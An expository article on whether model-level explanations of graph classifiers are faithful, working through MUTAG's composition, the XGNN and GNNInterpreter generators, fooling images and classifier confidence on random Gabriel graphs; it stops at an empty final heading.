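# Meaningless graphs with confident predictions: random inputs, graph classifiers and the faithfulness of model-level explanations

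## Graph classifiers, class probabilities and model-level explanations

A graph classifier is a neural network that assigns a whole graph, such as a molecule drawn as atoms joined by bonds, to one of several classes. A popular way to learn what the network responds to is to search for a graph that it assigns to a chosen class with the highest possible probability. Researchers then offer that graph as a model-level explanation, an account of what the classifier responds to for the class as a whole. When the classifier is trained on molecules, the search often produces a graph that depicts no possible molecule.

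A classifier that is accurate on real molecules can also make confident predictions about random graphs. In *GNNInterpreter*, Wang and Shen (2022) trained a classifier on MUTAG, a small dataset of compounds sorted by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, and reported a test accuracy of 0.947. On 1,000 randomly wired graphs, the classifier's average probability for the class Nonmutagen was 0.932. For graphs that their search generated to represent each of the two classes, the average probability of the intended class was 1.000.

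### From atoms to a class probability

Nitrobenzene is small enough to work through step by step. It is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens) attached. Its graph has nine nodes and nine edges, because MUTAG's graphs leave out hydrogen. Two tables of numbers describe the graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every atom, with a 1 where a bond joins two atoms and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per atom. In *XGNN*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) give $X$ seven columns (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, iodine, chlorine, bromine) and put a 1 in the column for the atom's element. They ignore bond types, so single and double bonds get the same entry in $A$.

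Each layer of the network then recomputes every atom's row from its own row and those of its neighbours. This is message passing. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the type that both teams trained on MUTAG, the update is

$$X_{i+1} = f\left(D^{-1/2}\hat{A}D^{-1/2}X_iW_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{A} = A + I$ links each atom to itself, so that the update includes the atom's own features. $D$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees (counting the self-link), which keeps atoms with many links from dominating the update. Training adjusts the weights in $W_i$, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

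For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and keep only the columns for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The nitrogen starts as (0, 1, 0). It has three neighbours and a self-link, so its degree is 4, while each oxygen has degree 2. The layer multiplies each neighbour's row by one over the square root of the product of the two degrees. Each oxygen therefore contributes about 0.35, and the carbon and the nitrogen itself contribute 0.25 each. The nitrogen's new row is (0.25, 0.25, 0.71), which represents a nitrogen next to a carbon and a good deal of oxygen. The carbon on the far side of the ring has only carbon neighbours and stays at (1, 0, 0). Nothing from the nitrogen's row reaches this carbon in either MUTAG classifier, because it is four bonds away and their three layers carry information across at most three.

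The readout combines the atom rows into one vector for the whole molecule, called the graph embedding, by adding the rows, averaging them or taking the maximum in each column. Both MUTAG classifiers use the average. For nitrobenzene, after the single layer above, the average is roughly (0.67, 0.13, 0.19). In a trained classifier the embedding is much longer (64 numbers in both of these), and its entries no longer stand for chemical elements.

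Two ordinary dense layers turn the embedding into one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into class probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose nitrobenzene gets a logit of 0.5 for Mutagen and 3.5 for Nonmutagen (invented numbers). The probability of Nonmutagen is then $e^{3.5}/(e^{3.5}+e^{0.5})$, about 0.95. Logits of −6 and −3 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the two logits. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the classifier has no third output for "this is not a molecule", so it has to assign even a random graph to one of the two classes. This doesn't explain why it does so with such high confidence.

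Names for these quantities vary between papers. Yuan and colleagues use "class score" for the probability, while Wang and Shen use it for both the logit and the softmax output.

### What MUTAG contains

The MUTAG dataset comes from *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, in which Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues (1991) gathered published Ames test results for more than 200 compounds. The test measures whether a chemical causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. MUTAG consists of the 188 compounds to which they fitted a regression. In *Theories for mutagenicity*, Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) treated the data as a classification problem, labelling a compound active if the logarithm of its mutagenicity is positive and inactive if it is zero or negative. This gives 125 active compounds and 63 inactive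 ones.

The graphs average 17.93 nodes and 19.79 edges, according to the dataset table in *Maximum Entropy Weighted Independent Set Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2021). *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph kernels in chemistry, repeats larger averages of 26 atoms and 27.9 bonds, which presumably include the hydrogens.

With so few molecules, the accuracy figures need some care. Always answering "active" is right 66% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues report that in 1996 a regression and a small neural network, both using features hand-picked by chemists, reached 0.89 on held-out compounds. Wang and Shen's 0.947 may not be comparable, because it probably covers the whole dataset, training molecules included. They describe no split between training and test molecules, and 0.9468 matches 178 correct predictions out of 188. They also give an F1 score for each class (a measure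 that combines how many of its predictions are right with how many of its members it finds), and those scores fit 123 of the 125 mutagens and 55 of the 63 nonmutagens being classified correctly. Yuan and colleagues say that their 0.963 is a training accuracy, so how well either classifier does on unseen molecules is an open question.

A more serious problem concerns the nitro group. Papers on explanation often take it as the mark of the mutagenic class. Yuan and colleagues treat it as a chemical fact that carbon rings and nitro groups are mutagenic, and they read their explanation graphs in that light. Wang and Shen are more careful and say that molecules with more nitro groups are more likely to be mutagenic. But all 188 compounds are nitro compounds. The title of the 1991 paper already indicates as much, and *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of graph-learning benchmarks, describes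 the dataset in the same way. The mere presence of a nitro group cannot separate the two classes, because both have it. (Rings are no better, since every compound is aromatic or heteroaromatic and so contains one.)

The number of nitro groups could still differ between the classes. But Debnath and colleagues found that mutagenicity depended mainly on hydrophobicity and the energy of the lowest unoccupied molecular orbital. They modelled hydrophobicity by how a compound divides between octanol and water. The orbital energy is roughly a measure of how easily the molecule takes up an electron. Their regression also has a term for molecules with three or more fused rings. Hydrophobicity and orbital energy are properties of the whole molecule, and no motif (a small recurring subgraph) corresponds to either, so a graph classifier can at best learn structural features that correlate with them.

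A nitro group does not guarantee mutagenicity outside MUTAG either. Bacterial enzymes convert it into the compounds that damage DNA, but nitrobenzene itself is not mutagenic, and five of the nine nitrobenzenes in *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, a collection by a task force of Japanese drug manufacturers, tested negative.

Some of the confusion may come from a second dataset with nearly the same name. Mutagenicity has 4,337 molecules, with an average of 30.32 nodes and 30.77 edges, and comes from 2005 work by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi. It includes molecules without a nitro group, so the group can help distinguish the classes, and *NICE* (2026) treats the annotated nitro and amino groups as the correct explanations. Researchers sometimes mix the two datasets up. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) calls the 4,337-molecule dataset "Mutag" and names a benzene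 ring with a nitro group as the only motif that distinguishes the classes. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) credits the larger dataset to Debnath and colleagues. Findings about the nitro group in Mutagenicity need to be checked before they are applied to MUTAG.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining a classifier

An instance-level explanation concerns one input. For nitrobenzene, it would pick out the atoms and bonds that led to the model's prediction. GNNExplainer, an early method of this kind, learns a mask over the graph's edges and node features that preserves the prediction, then reports the parts with the highest mask values.

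A model-level explanation has no particular input. Yuan and colleagues, who introduced the idea for graph networks, define the task as finding

$$G^* = \underset{G}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(f(G) = c)$$

where $f$ is the trained classifier and $c$ the chosen class. Nothing in the formula requires $G$ to be a molecule, or to resemble one.

The main argument for model-level explanations is that they save labour. To judge a classifier from instance-level explanations, a person must inspect a great many of them, whereas a single graph per class takes a minute to inspect. Yuan and colleagues concede that model-level explanations are less precise, and they regard the two kinds as complementary.

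Either kind of explanation can be unfaithful or implausible, and the two faults are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the classifier computes, and plausible if it agrees with what a human expert would expect. Suppose a classifier measures only the share of oxygen atoms and answers Mutagen when the share is high. A long chain of oxygens would be a faithful explanation of that class, though chemically absurd. A drawing of a nitro group on a benzene ring would be plausible to a chemist but unfaithful, because it would suggest that the ring and the nitrogen matter to the classifier.

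Wang and Shen appeal to plausibility when they discuss their MUTAG results. Their explanation graph for Mutagen has five nitro groups and the one for Nonmutagen has no oxygen, which they call "perfectly aligned with our background knowledge". But every nonmutagen in MUTAG has a nitro group, and therefore at least two oxygens, so a graph without oxygen doesn't look like any member of the class it is supposed to explain. It may still be a faithful explanation. Wang and Shen also varied the number of nitro groups in a controlled test and watched the prediction change, which is much better evidence about the classifier than agreement with chemistry.

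### Three senses of "meaningless"

A critic who calls an explanation graph meaningless may have any of three complaints in mind, and they call for different remedies.

The graph may break the rules of its domain. Carbon forms at most four bonds, so a graph containing a carbon node with six neighbours cannot represent a real molecule. Yuan and colleagues penalise their generator whenever an atom has more neighbours than its valency allows, but they admit that graphs which pass this check may not be real compounds. The check is also loose because it counts neighbours, and their graphs do not distinguish single bonds from double bonds.

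The graph may also be off-distribution, or unlike the graphs on which the classifier was trained. Benzene is a valid molecule, but it has no nitro group, so nothing in MUTAG is like it. Even nitrobenzene falls just outside the dataset. *A Structural Feature-Based Approach for Comprehensive Graph Classification* (2024) reports that the smallest graph in MUTAG has 10 edges, and nitrobenzene has nine. Good accuracy on MUTAG does not show how the classifier treats graphs far from the data. Wang and Shen point out that the search for a high score can end at such a graph, which is a legitimate maximum but may reveal nothing about how the classifier handles real molecules.

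The last complaint is that the graph lacks the pattern that defines its class. Yuan and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Is_Acyclic, in which the label depends only on whether a graph contains a cycle. A tree offered as the explanation for "cyclic" is wrong, even if the classifier gives it a high probability for that class. The tree breaks no rule, and it may also be in-distribution, because the dataset's other class contains many trees.

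This last complaint is hard to bring against any MUTAG explanation, because the labels come from tests on bacteria and no known graph pattern defines them. A critic can fairly call a Mutagen explanation without a nitro group off-distribution, but cannot say that it lacks the defining feature of the class. The classifier assigns the random graphs to Nonmutagen, and it is hard even to guess what the defining feature of that class would be. Nonmutagen is also the smaller class, with 63 compounds against 125, so a simple bias towards the more common label would have put the random graphs in Mutagen.

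## How explanation generators arrive at meaningless graphs

An explanation graph comes from a search whose main aim is to make the classifier's output for a chosen class as large as possible, whereas no search produced the random graphs that Wang and Shen's classifier assigned to Nonmutagen. Yuan and colleagues maximise the class probability, while Wang and Shen maximise the logit and add some further terms. A search that maximises the probability has almost nothing left to gain at 0.999, but because a logit has no upper limit, a search that maximises it can keep changing the graph long after the probability rounds to 1.000.

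The imaginary classifier that measures only the share of oxygen atoms, $s$, shows where either search can end. Its Mutagen logit exceeds its Nonmutagen logit by $30(s - 0.2)$. Nitrobenzene has two oxygens among nine atoms and gets a Mutagen probability of 0.66. Adding a second nitro group raises the share to four in twelve and the probability to 0.98. The maximum is at $s = 1$, a graph of only oxygen atoms, where the logits differ by 24 and the probability is 1 to ten decimal places. The classifier might do quite well on real nitro compounds even though the graph that maximizes its prediction looks nothing like one.

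Real classifiers have more complicated maxima, but the data constrain them little more. More than $10^{45}$ different graphs are possible with 18 nodes, about the MUTAG average, and seven elements to choose from, while MUTAG contains only 188 molecules. For any other graph, the output is whatever the learned weights happen to produce, and nothing keeps a search for the highest output close to the molecules in the dataset.

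Bayes' rule puts the point more exactly:

$$P(c \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(G)}$$

The search maximises the classifier's estimate of $P(c \mid G)$, not $P(G \mid c)$, which is high for typical members of class $c$. $P(c \mid G)$ can be close to 1 even for a graph that almost never occurs in class $c$, provided it occurs far more rarely in the other class. For a graph that occurs in neither class, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the data do not determine which class the classifier should predict.

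### Fooling images

Researchers working on images found this problem years before anyone tried the search on graphs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images for two networks, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet). For each category, the algorithm kept the image with the highest confidence so far, mutated it at random, and replaced it whenever a mutant got a higher confidence.

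On digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like digits. High confidence was harder to reach on photographs. When the algorithm mutated pixels one by one, the median was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. A second version generated each image with a small network that tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns, and its median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Following the classifier's gradient instead of using evolution also gave mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence.

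Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable pictures, but called the results fooling images. They suggest that the same algorithm could help researchers visualise what a network has learned, and Wang and Shen cite the paper as a precedent for their own objective. The result of the same optimisation is therefore called a fooling image in one literature and an explanation in another.

The images contained features of their categories, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search needs only the features that set a category apart, and can leave out everything else that a typical member has. Many images repeated one element many times. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the confidence often fell a little, so the repetition contributed to it. They concluded that the networks had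 learned small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. Wang and Shen's Mutagen graph, with its five nitro groups, looks like the same effect in a molecule.

Their main hypothesis is that a classifier only has to divide the input space between the categories. The region it assigns to a category can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy, and an input far from the region's boundaries may get a very high confidence. A model that also estimated $P(X)$, how likely the input is to occur, could discount confident predictions for unlikely inputs.

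Giving the networks an extra category for fooling images helped a good deal on ImageNet, where the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. It did not help on digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining on the latest fooling images. Both MUTAG classifiers lack such a category, which would be a third output. Given these mixed results, adding one to a graph classifier might or might not help.

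### Fooling inputs and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a different thing, because it starts from a real input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for the solution of a problem of this kind:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $r$ is the change made to it, $l$ is a wrong label chosen in advance, and the last condition keeps the pixel values in range. On AlexNet, the ImageNet architecture that Nguyen and colleagues also tested, the changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to see.

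In this case the prediction is plainly an error, since the altered picture of a lion still shows a lion. A fooling image has no original to compare it with and belongs to none of the categories. The network has to pick one anyway, so only its confidence needs explaining. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, still uses the older definition and remarks that a changed label would seem trivial if the new input did not resemble the old one.

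The two phenomena may share a cause. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.5 (an invented figure) and a shift of 0.01, the output rises by 3.9, enough to raise a probability from 0.12 to 0.88. Many tiny shifts thus add up to an adversarial example. If the search takes large steps in the same directions, a linear output keeps rising, as in the oxygen classifier, and the input ends up far from the data with very high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues cite the linearity result in support of their own account.

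The distinction is less clear for graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and no change to it is imperceptible. A counterfactual explanation, an instance-level method, looks for a small change to one graph that alters the predicted class. This is formally close to the problem Szegedy and colleagues studied, and it can also produce meaningless graphs. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) reports that one such method, CF-GNNExplainer, exploits the classifier's off-distribution behaviour by producing subgraphs that get the target label but contain nothing characteristic of the target class. In a test with trees and cyclic graphs, the outputs of competing methods stayed among the trees on a map of the graphs' structure and features. A method that only deletes edges could not avoid this, since deleting edges from a tree cannot create a cycle. The paper concedes that the effect persists in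 the method it proposes.

### XGNN builds a graph edge by edge

XGNN, the generator of Yuan and colleagues, begins with a single atom and adds one edge at a time. A separate graph network takes the partial graph and a list of atoms it may add as input, and outputs a probability for each possible starting node of the next edge. After sampling a starting node, it chooses the ending node in the same way. The new edge can connect two existing atoms, closing a ring, or attach a new atom.

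Adding an edge is a discrete step, so the classifier's gradient cannot guide it directly. Yuan and colleagues train the generator by reinforcement learning instead. After step $t$ it receives the reward

$$R_t = \Big(p_c(G_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(p_c(G^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{t,r}$$

The first term is the class probability of the graph with its new edge, minus $1/\ell$, the probability from an even guess among $\ell$ classes. For the second term, the generator completes the new graph $m$ times (ten in the experiments), and the classifier scores each finished graph $G^{(i)}$. These trial completions, called rollouts, are included so that an edge is also rewarded for what it makes possible later. The last term penalizes breaking a rule.

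Suppose a new edge on MUTAG, with two classes and $\lambda_1 = 1$, gives a probability of 0.8 and the ten rollouts average 0.95. The reward is then 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, and the edge stays. If the edge gave a carbon its fifth neighbour, the total reward would be −1 regardless of the probability. Whenever the reward is negative, the algorithm also returns to the previous graph.

XGNN's rules allow at most one edge between two atoms, cap the number of atoms, and limit each atom's neighbours to its valency. They exclude some absurd graphs, but XGNN chooses among the graphs they permit by class probability alone. A chain of oxygen atoms satisfies the rules because no oxygen has more than two neighbours, so XGNN could still return the graph that maximises the oxygen classifier's output within the size limit.

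Starting from a carbon atom, the generator produced Mutagen graphs with carbon rings and nitro groups. The Nonmutagen graphs often contained chlorine, and Yuan and colleagues observed that chlorine, bromine and fluorine together always led to a Nonmutagen prediction. But when they started from other atoms and limited the graphs to five nodes, they found graphs with chlorine that the classifier assigned to Mutagen. They see this as a possible weakness of the classifier and suggest training it with more emphasis on chlorine compounds. However, the classifier may never have followed a rule about chlorine. The researchers inferred that rule from a handful of optimised graphs, and an atom can appear in such a graph because it does not lower the score.

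Wang and Shen later ran XGNN on their own MUTAG classifier with the published settings. Over 1,000 explanation graphs per class, the average probability of the intended class was 0.986 for Mutagen (standard deviation 0.057) and 0.991 for Nonmutagen (standard deviation 0.083). With averages so close to 1, standard deviations this large mean that most graphs scored nearly 1 and a few scored far lower.

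Results were more mixed on Is_Acyclic, the synthetic dataset of cyclic and acyclic graphs. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the graphs generated for "cyclic" always contained a cycle. With a limit of three nodes, the best graph reached a probability of only 0.7544, which they say is the highest for any graph of that size. Wang and Shen could not load the original classifier, so they trained a new one on the dataset. Despite long tuning, XGNN never generated a graph with more than two nodes for either class, and its "cyclic" graphs had an average probability of 0.076 for that class.

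The roll-back step may be part of the reason. A generator that starts from one node has to build a tree before it can close a cycle. If the classifier gives that tree a low probability of being cyclic, the reward is negative and the algorithm undoes the step, unless the rollouts find a cycle. This would not explain the result for the acyclic class, where the two-node graph already scored 0.927 and nothing obvious prevented it from growing.

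### GNNInterpreter adjusts every edge at once

Wang and Shen's generator, GNNInterpreter, fixes a maximum number of nodes and stores a probability $\theta_{ij}$ for every possible edge, along with a probability for each element at each node. The search adjusts all of these probabilities together instead of building a graph in steps. At the end, it draws a graph from the probabilities, deciding each edge independently.

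To improve the probabilities by gradient ascent, the search needs to know how the logit responds to a slightly stronger edge, and an ordinary edge is either 0 or 1. Wang and Shen therefore let it take values in between during the search:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}}$$

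Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$, which they set to 0.2, controls how close the values come to 0 or 1. For an edge with $\theta_{ij} = 0.5$, a draw of $\epsilon = 0.7$ gives 0.986, almost a full edge, and $\epsilon = 0.3$ gives 0.014. About a fifth of the draws for such an edge fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The classifier never met a fractional bond in training, so the gradients that guide the search come partly from inputs that no molecule could supply. (The final graphs have whole edges, and the probabilities that Wang and Shen report are for those.)

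The objective has two main parts:

$$\max_G\; \phi_c(G) + \mu\,\cos\!\big(\psi(G), \bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the logit of class $c$, $\psi(G)$ is the graph embedding, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in that class. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Wang and Shen added the cosine term to keep the search near the data without the handwritten chemical rules that XGNN requires. They set its weight $\mu$ to 10 on MUTAG, so that it would capture the rules of chemistry implicitly, and to 1 on their other datasets.

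Several penalties act on the edge probabilities, but none enforces valency. One grows once the expected number of edges passes a budget $B$, because the graph could otherwise keep growing by repeating whatever pattern raises the logit. A second, meant to keep the graph connected, penalises differences between the probabilities of edges that share a node. On its own, this term is zero for both an empty graph and a complete one, so it does little to favour molecular shapes. Two more penalties keep the numbers $\omega_{ij}$ small, since the gradient fades when they grow large.

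GNNInterpreter's graphs received an average predicted probability of 1.000 (standard deviation 0.000) for both MUTAG classes, higher than XGNN's. GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class, and XGNN took 128. Wang and Shen treat the higher probabilities as a sign that their graphs represent the classes better. The comparison shows only that GNNInterpreter is better at finding graphs with a high output, and it has more freedom to do so because XGNN must respect valency.

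Wang and Shen then removed the similarity term and generated graphs for Mutagen again. The logit rose clearly, and the nitro groups disappeared. They conclude that the term is needed for a meaningful explanation. The result is convincing evidence that the unconstrained maximum lies off-distribution, although they show only two graphs for each setting.

The same experiment raises doubt about the nitro groups in the published explanation. If graphs without nitro groups get a higher Mutagen logit, then nitro groups are not what maximizes the output. The similarity term pulls the search towards the class's average embedding, which reflects nitro groups whether or not the classifier uses them to tell the classes apart, because every mutagen in MUTAG has one. Wang and Shen's controlled test does show that adding nitro groups moves this classifier's prediction towards Mutagen, so they can count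 as evidence for the class even if some other structure, which looks nothing like a molecule, counts for more.

For Nonmutagen, the similarity term didn't even bring back the nitro group. With $\mu$ at 10, the search still ended with a graph that had no oxygen.

### Graphs that pass the similarity test

*GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the similarity term is too weak. It shows two explanation graphs for the Nonmutagen class, each with a probability of nearly 100% and a cosine similarity above 0.9. In one, almost every pair of atoms is joined, while the other is close to a single path. Both would score very well on Wang and Shen's main objective, but neither looks like a compound from MUTAG, where every molecule has a ring and no atom has more than a few neighbours.

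A limit on the number of edges, such as GNNInterpreter's budget, rules out the nearly complete graph but not the path, because a path through $n$ atoms has $n - 1$ edges, the fewest needed to connect them. Any molecule of $n$ atoms with a ring has more.

The one-layer network from the nitrobenzene example shows how a similarity can stay so high. Joining every pair of the same nine atoms makes 36 bonds instead of nine. With the identity matrix as weights and an average as readout, the cosine between this graph's embedding and nitrobenzene's is still above 0.998. It is also above 0.998 when the atoms form a line of six carbons followed by the nitrogen and the two oxygens. The embedding mostly reflects how much of each element the graph contains, so rewiring hardly changes it. A trained three-layer network can separate graphs much better. But the similarity term still measures closeness in the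 classifier's own embedding, so it cannot penalise any difference that the classifier discards.

The two pictures show that a high probability and a high similarity together do not guarantee a molecule-like graph, but they cannot show how often the search ends at a graph unlike a molecule. They come from a team promoting a rival generator, which learns to imitate the real graphs, and both are from the class to which Wang and Shen's classifier already assigned most random graphs. Yue and colleagues call the graphs invalid because they tell a user nothing. One could reply that a user can learn from the path that this classifier assigns a probability close to 1 to Nonmutagen even for a graph with no ring.

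The search settings also matter. Wang and Shen tuned the penalty weights separately for each class by grid search, and the weight on the edge budget ranges from 1 to 10,000 across their datasets. Yue and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of settings for GNNInterpreter and gave it up to twice the training time of their own method, but got no valid graph for several classes in the synthetic datasets. They blame the loss of the original datasets and a lack of guidance on settings, although Wang and Shen do list their penalty weights. For both methods, Yue and colleagues picked the best graphs by inspecting them and using their knowledge of the datasets, which favours plausible graphs over those the objective ranks highest.

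## What trained classifiers predict for random graphs

Generators look for graphs that raise a classifier's output, so the confidence they find might be rare among graphs in general. Random graphs offer a way to check. Wang and Shen tested six classifiers, one per dataset, on 1,000 random graphs each. The graphs had the dataset's average number of nodes, and Wang and Shen recorded the mean and standard deviation of the class probabilities. They wanted a baseline for GNNInterpreter's graphs to beat, and they mention only briefly that on four of the datasets the classifiers mostly assigned the random graphs to what they call the negative class.

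Besides MUTAG and Is_Acyclic, they used four synthetic datasets of their own:

- In Cyclicity every edge is red or green, and the label depends on whether the graph has a cycle of a single colour.
- In ColorConsistency a graph is Consistent if every edge has the colour that results from mixing the colours of its two nodes.
- Motif has one class for each of four small coloured motifs, and a class Others for graphs with none of them.
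- Shape has lollipops, wheels, grids, stars and, again, Others.

### Gabriel graphs

The random graphs are Gabriel graphs, built from points scattered in the plane. Two points share an edge if no other point lies inside the circle whose diameter is the line between them. This rule usually connects close neighbours but not distant points, so the graph looks like an irregular net. It is always connected and its edges never cross.

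This makes them a rather special kind of random graph. If the points fall evenly over a square, 18 of them give roughly 27 edges, while MUTAG molecules of about that size average 19.79. The number of independent cycles in a connected graph is edges minus nodes plus one, which gives about ten for the random graph and about three for the molecule.

A Gabriel graph also never contains four nodes that are all joined to one another. Any four points in the plane include three that form an angle of 90 degrees or more. The point at that angle lies inside the circle whose diameter is the line between the other two (or, very rarely, exactly on the circle), so those two get no edge. Several classes in Motif and Shape require four such nodes, so no Gabriel graph can belong to them.

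### The results

The table gives the probabilities that Wang and Shen report for random graphs and for the graphs GNNInterpreter generated for the same class. The largest possible spread is calculated here from their means.

| Dataset | Class | Random graphs (mean ± standard deviation) | Largest possible standard deviation | GNNInterpreter's graphs (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Nonmutagen | 0.932 ± 0.251 | 0.252 | 1.000 |
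| Is_Acyclic | Acyclic | 0.857 ± 0.155 | 0.350 | 1.000 |
| Cyclicity | Acyclic | 0.962 ± 0.183 | 0.191 | 1.000 |
| Cyclicity | Red Cyclic | 0.023 ± 0.143 | 0.150 | 1.000 |
| Cyclicity | Green Cyclic | 0.015 ± 0.118 | 0.122 | 1.000 |
| ColorConsistency | Inconsistent | 0.983 ± 0.118 | 0.129 | 1.000 |
| Motif | each of the four motifs | 0.000 ± 0.000 | – | 0.918 to 1.000 |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.214 ± 0.301 | 0.410 | 0.742 |
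| Shape | Grid | 0.151 ± 0.307 | 0.358 | 0.996 |
| Shape | Wheel | 0.000 ± 0.000 | – | 0.989 |
| Shape | Star | 0.000 ± 0.000 | – | 1.000 |

Wang and Shen do not list a probability for the Others class on Motif or Shape. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, its probability was practically 1.000 on Motif and 0.635 on Shape.

For Mutagen the baseline is 0.068, so the search clearly achieved something when it reached 1.000. For Nonmutagen it had almost nothing to add.

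### What the spread implies

An average of 0.932 could mean that every random graph got about 0.93, or that most got 1 and a few got 0. The standard deviation can tell these apart, although Wang and Shen do not use it this way. A probability $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so $p^2 \le p$, and therefore

$$\sigma^2 = \overline{p^2} - \bar{p}^{\,2} \;\le\; \bar{p} - \bar{p}^{\,2} = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ reaches its limit only if every probability is exactly 0 or 1. For a mean of 0.932 that limit is 0.252, and the reported value is 0.251.

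The gap between the two sides is the average of $p(1-p)$. For any graph with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, $p(1-p)$ is at least 0.09. Even allowing for the largest possible rounding error, the average gap on MUTAG is at most about 0.0011, so no more than about 12 in 1,000 graphs can fall in that range. The classifier gave confident predictions for nearly all the rest, about 7% as Mutagen and the remainder as Nonmutagen. The 0.932 is therefore mostly the share of graphs classified as Nonmutagen.

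The Cyclicity and ColorConsistency classifiers were nearly as confident. By the same reasoning, they gave at most about 4% of their random graphs a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for the favoured class.

For Is_Acyclic, by contrast, the standard deviation is less than half the possible maximum, and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.099, the same as if every graph had received a probability of 0.89. The classifier tended to predict Acyclic, but not with near certainty. It takes the maximum at the readout, while the MUTAG classifier takes the average, which may or may not explain the difference.

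### Which of these predictions are wrong

A confident prediction for a random graph isn't automatically a mistake, and the six datasets differ a good deal in this respect.

The clearest failure is on Is_Acyclic. A Gabriel graph on 28 points has roughly 45 edges, while a tree on 28 nodes has only 27, so practically all the random graphs contain cycles and should be classified as Cyclic. Yet the mean and standard deviation imply that the classifier assigned more than 0.5 to Acyclic for at least 84% of them (by Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far to one side of a mean). Wang and Shen report a test accuracy of 1.000 for this classifier, so it evidently did not need a general test for cycles to classify the dataset's held-out graphs perfectly.

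Neither MUTAG label applies to a compound that cannot exist, because nobody can run an Ames test on it. The 93% are therefore no more wrong than the 7%, but one can object to the classifier's confidence.

In ColorConsistency, the more common prediction is probably right. If the node and edge colours are random, the chance that all of the roughly 90 edges match their nodes is negligible. The few graphs that the classifier confidently called Consistent would then be the errors.

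Cyclicity is harder to judge, because its Acyclic class also includes graphs with a cycle of mixed colours. A Gabriel graph of this size has dozens of cycles, many of them mixed. But it could easily also have a red triangle in one place and a green one in another, and the class definitions do not cover that case. The training data contained no such graphs, because Wang and Shen's procedure removes edges until at most one cycle remains. Wang and Shen do not describe how they coloured the random graphs.

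The Motif classifier assigned the random graphs to the class Others, which is almost certain to be correct because of how the graphs were built. Complete-4, Complete-5 and House-X (a square with both diagonals and a roof) all contain four mutually joined nodes, and the random graphs cannot, because they are Gabriel graphs. Only a plain House with the right five colours could appear by chance. The zeros in the table are correct, but the random graphs were a very easy test.

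Shape also has an Others class, but its classifier did worse. If no random graph had received a probability above 0.5 for Grid, the standard deviation for that class could not have exceeded 0.23, but it was 0.307. The classifier must therefore have given at least 8% of the graphs a Grid probability above 0.5, and a similar calculation gives at least 5% for Lollipop. The Lollipop predictions are plainly wrong, because a lollipop's head has at least four nodes, all joined to one another.

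The Grid predictions are also wrong, but easier to understand. The Others class in this dataset consists of binomial random graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of being connected, between 0.2 and 1. With 30 nodes, that gives at least 87 edges on average, while a Gabriel graph has about 50 and a five-by-six grid has 49. So the random graphs were off-distribution even for the class meant for them. An Others class only protects a classifier against the kinds of unusual input included in its training examples. Similarly, the extra category for fooling images worked on ImageNet but failed on digits.

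### One classifier and one kind of random graph

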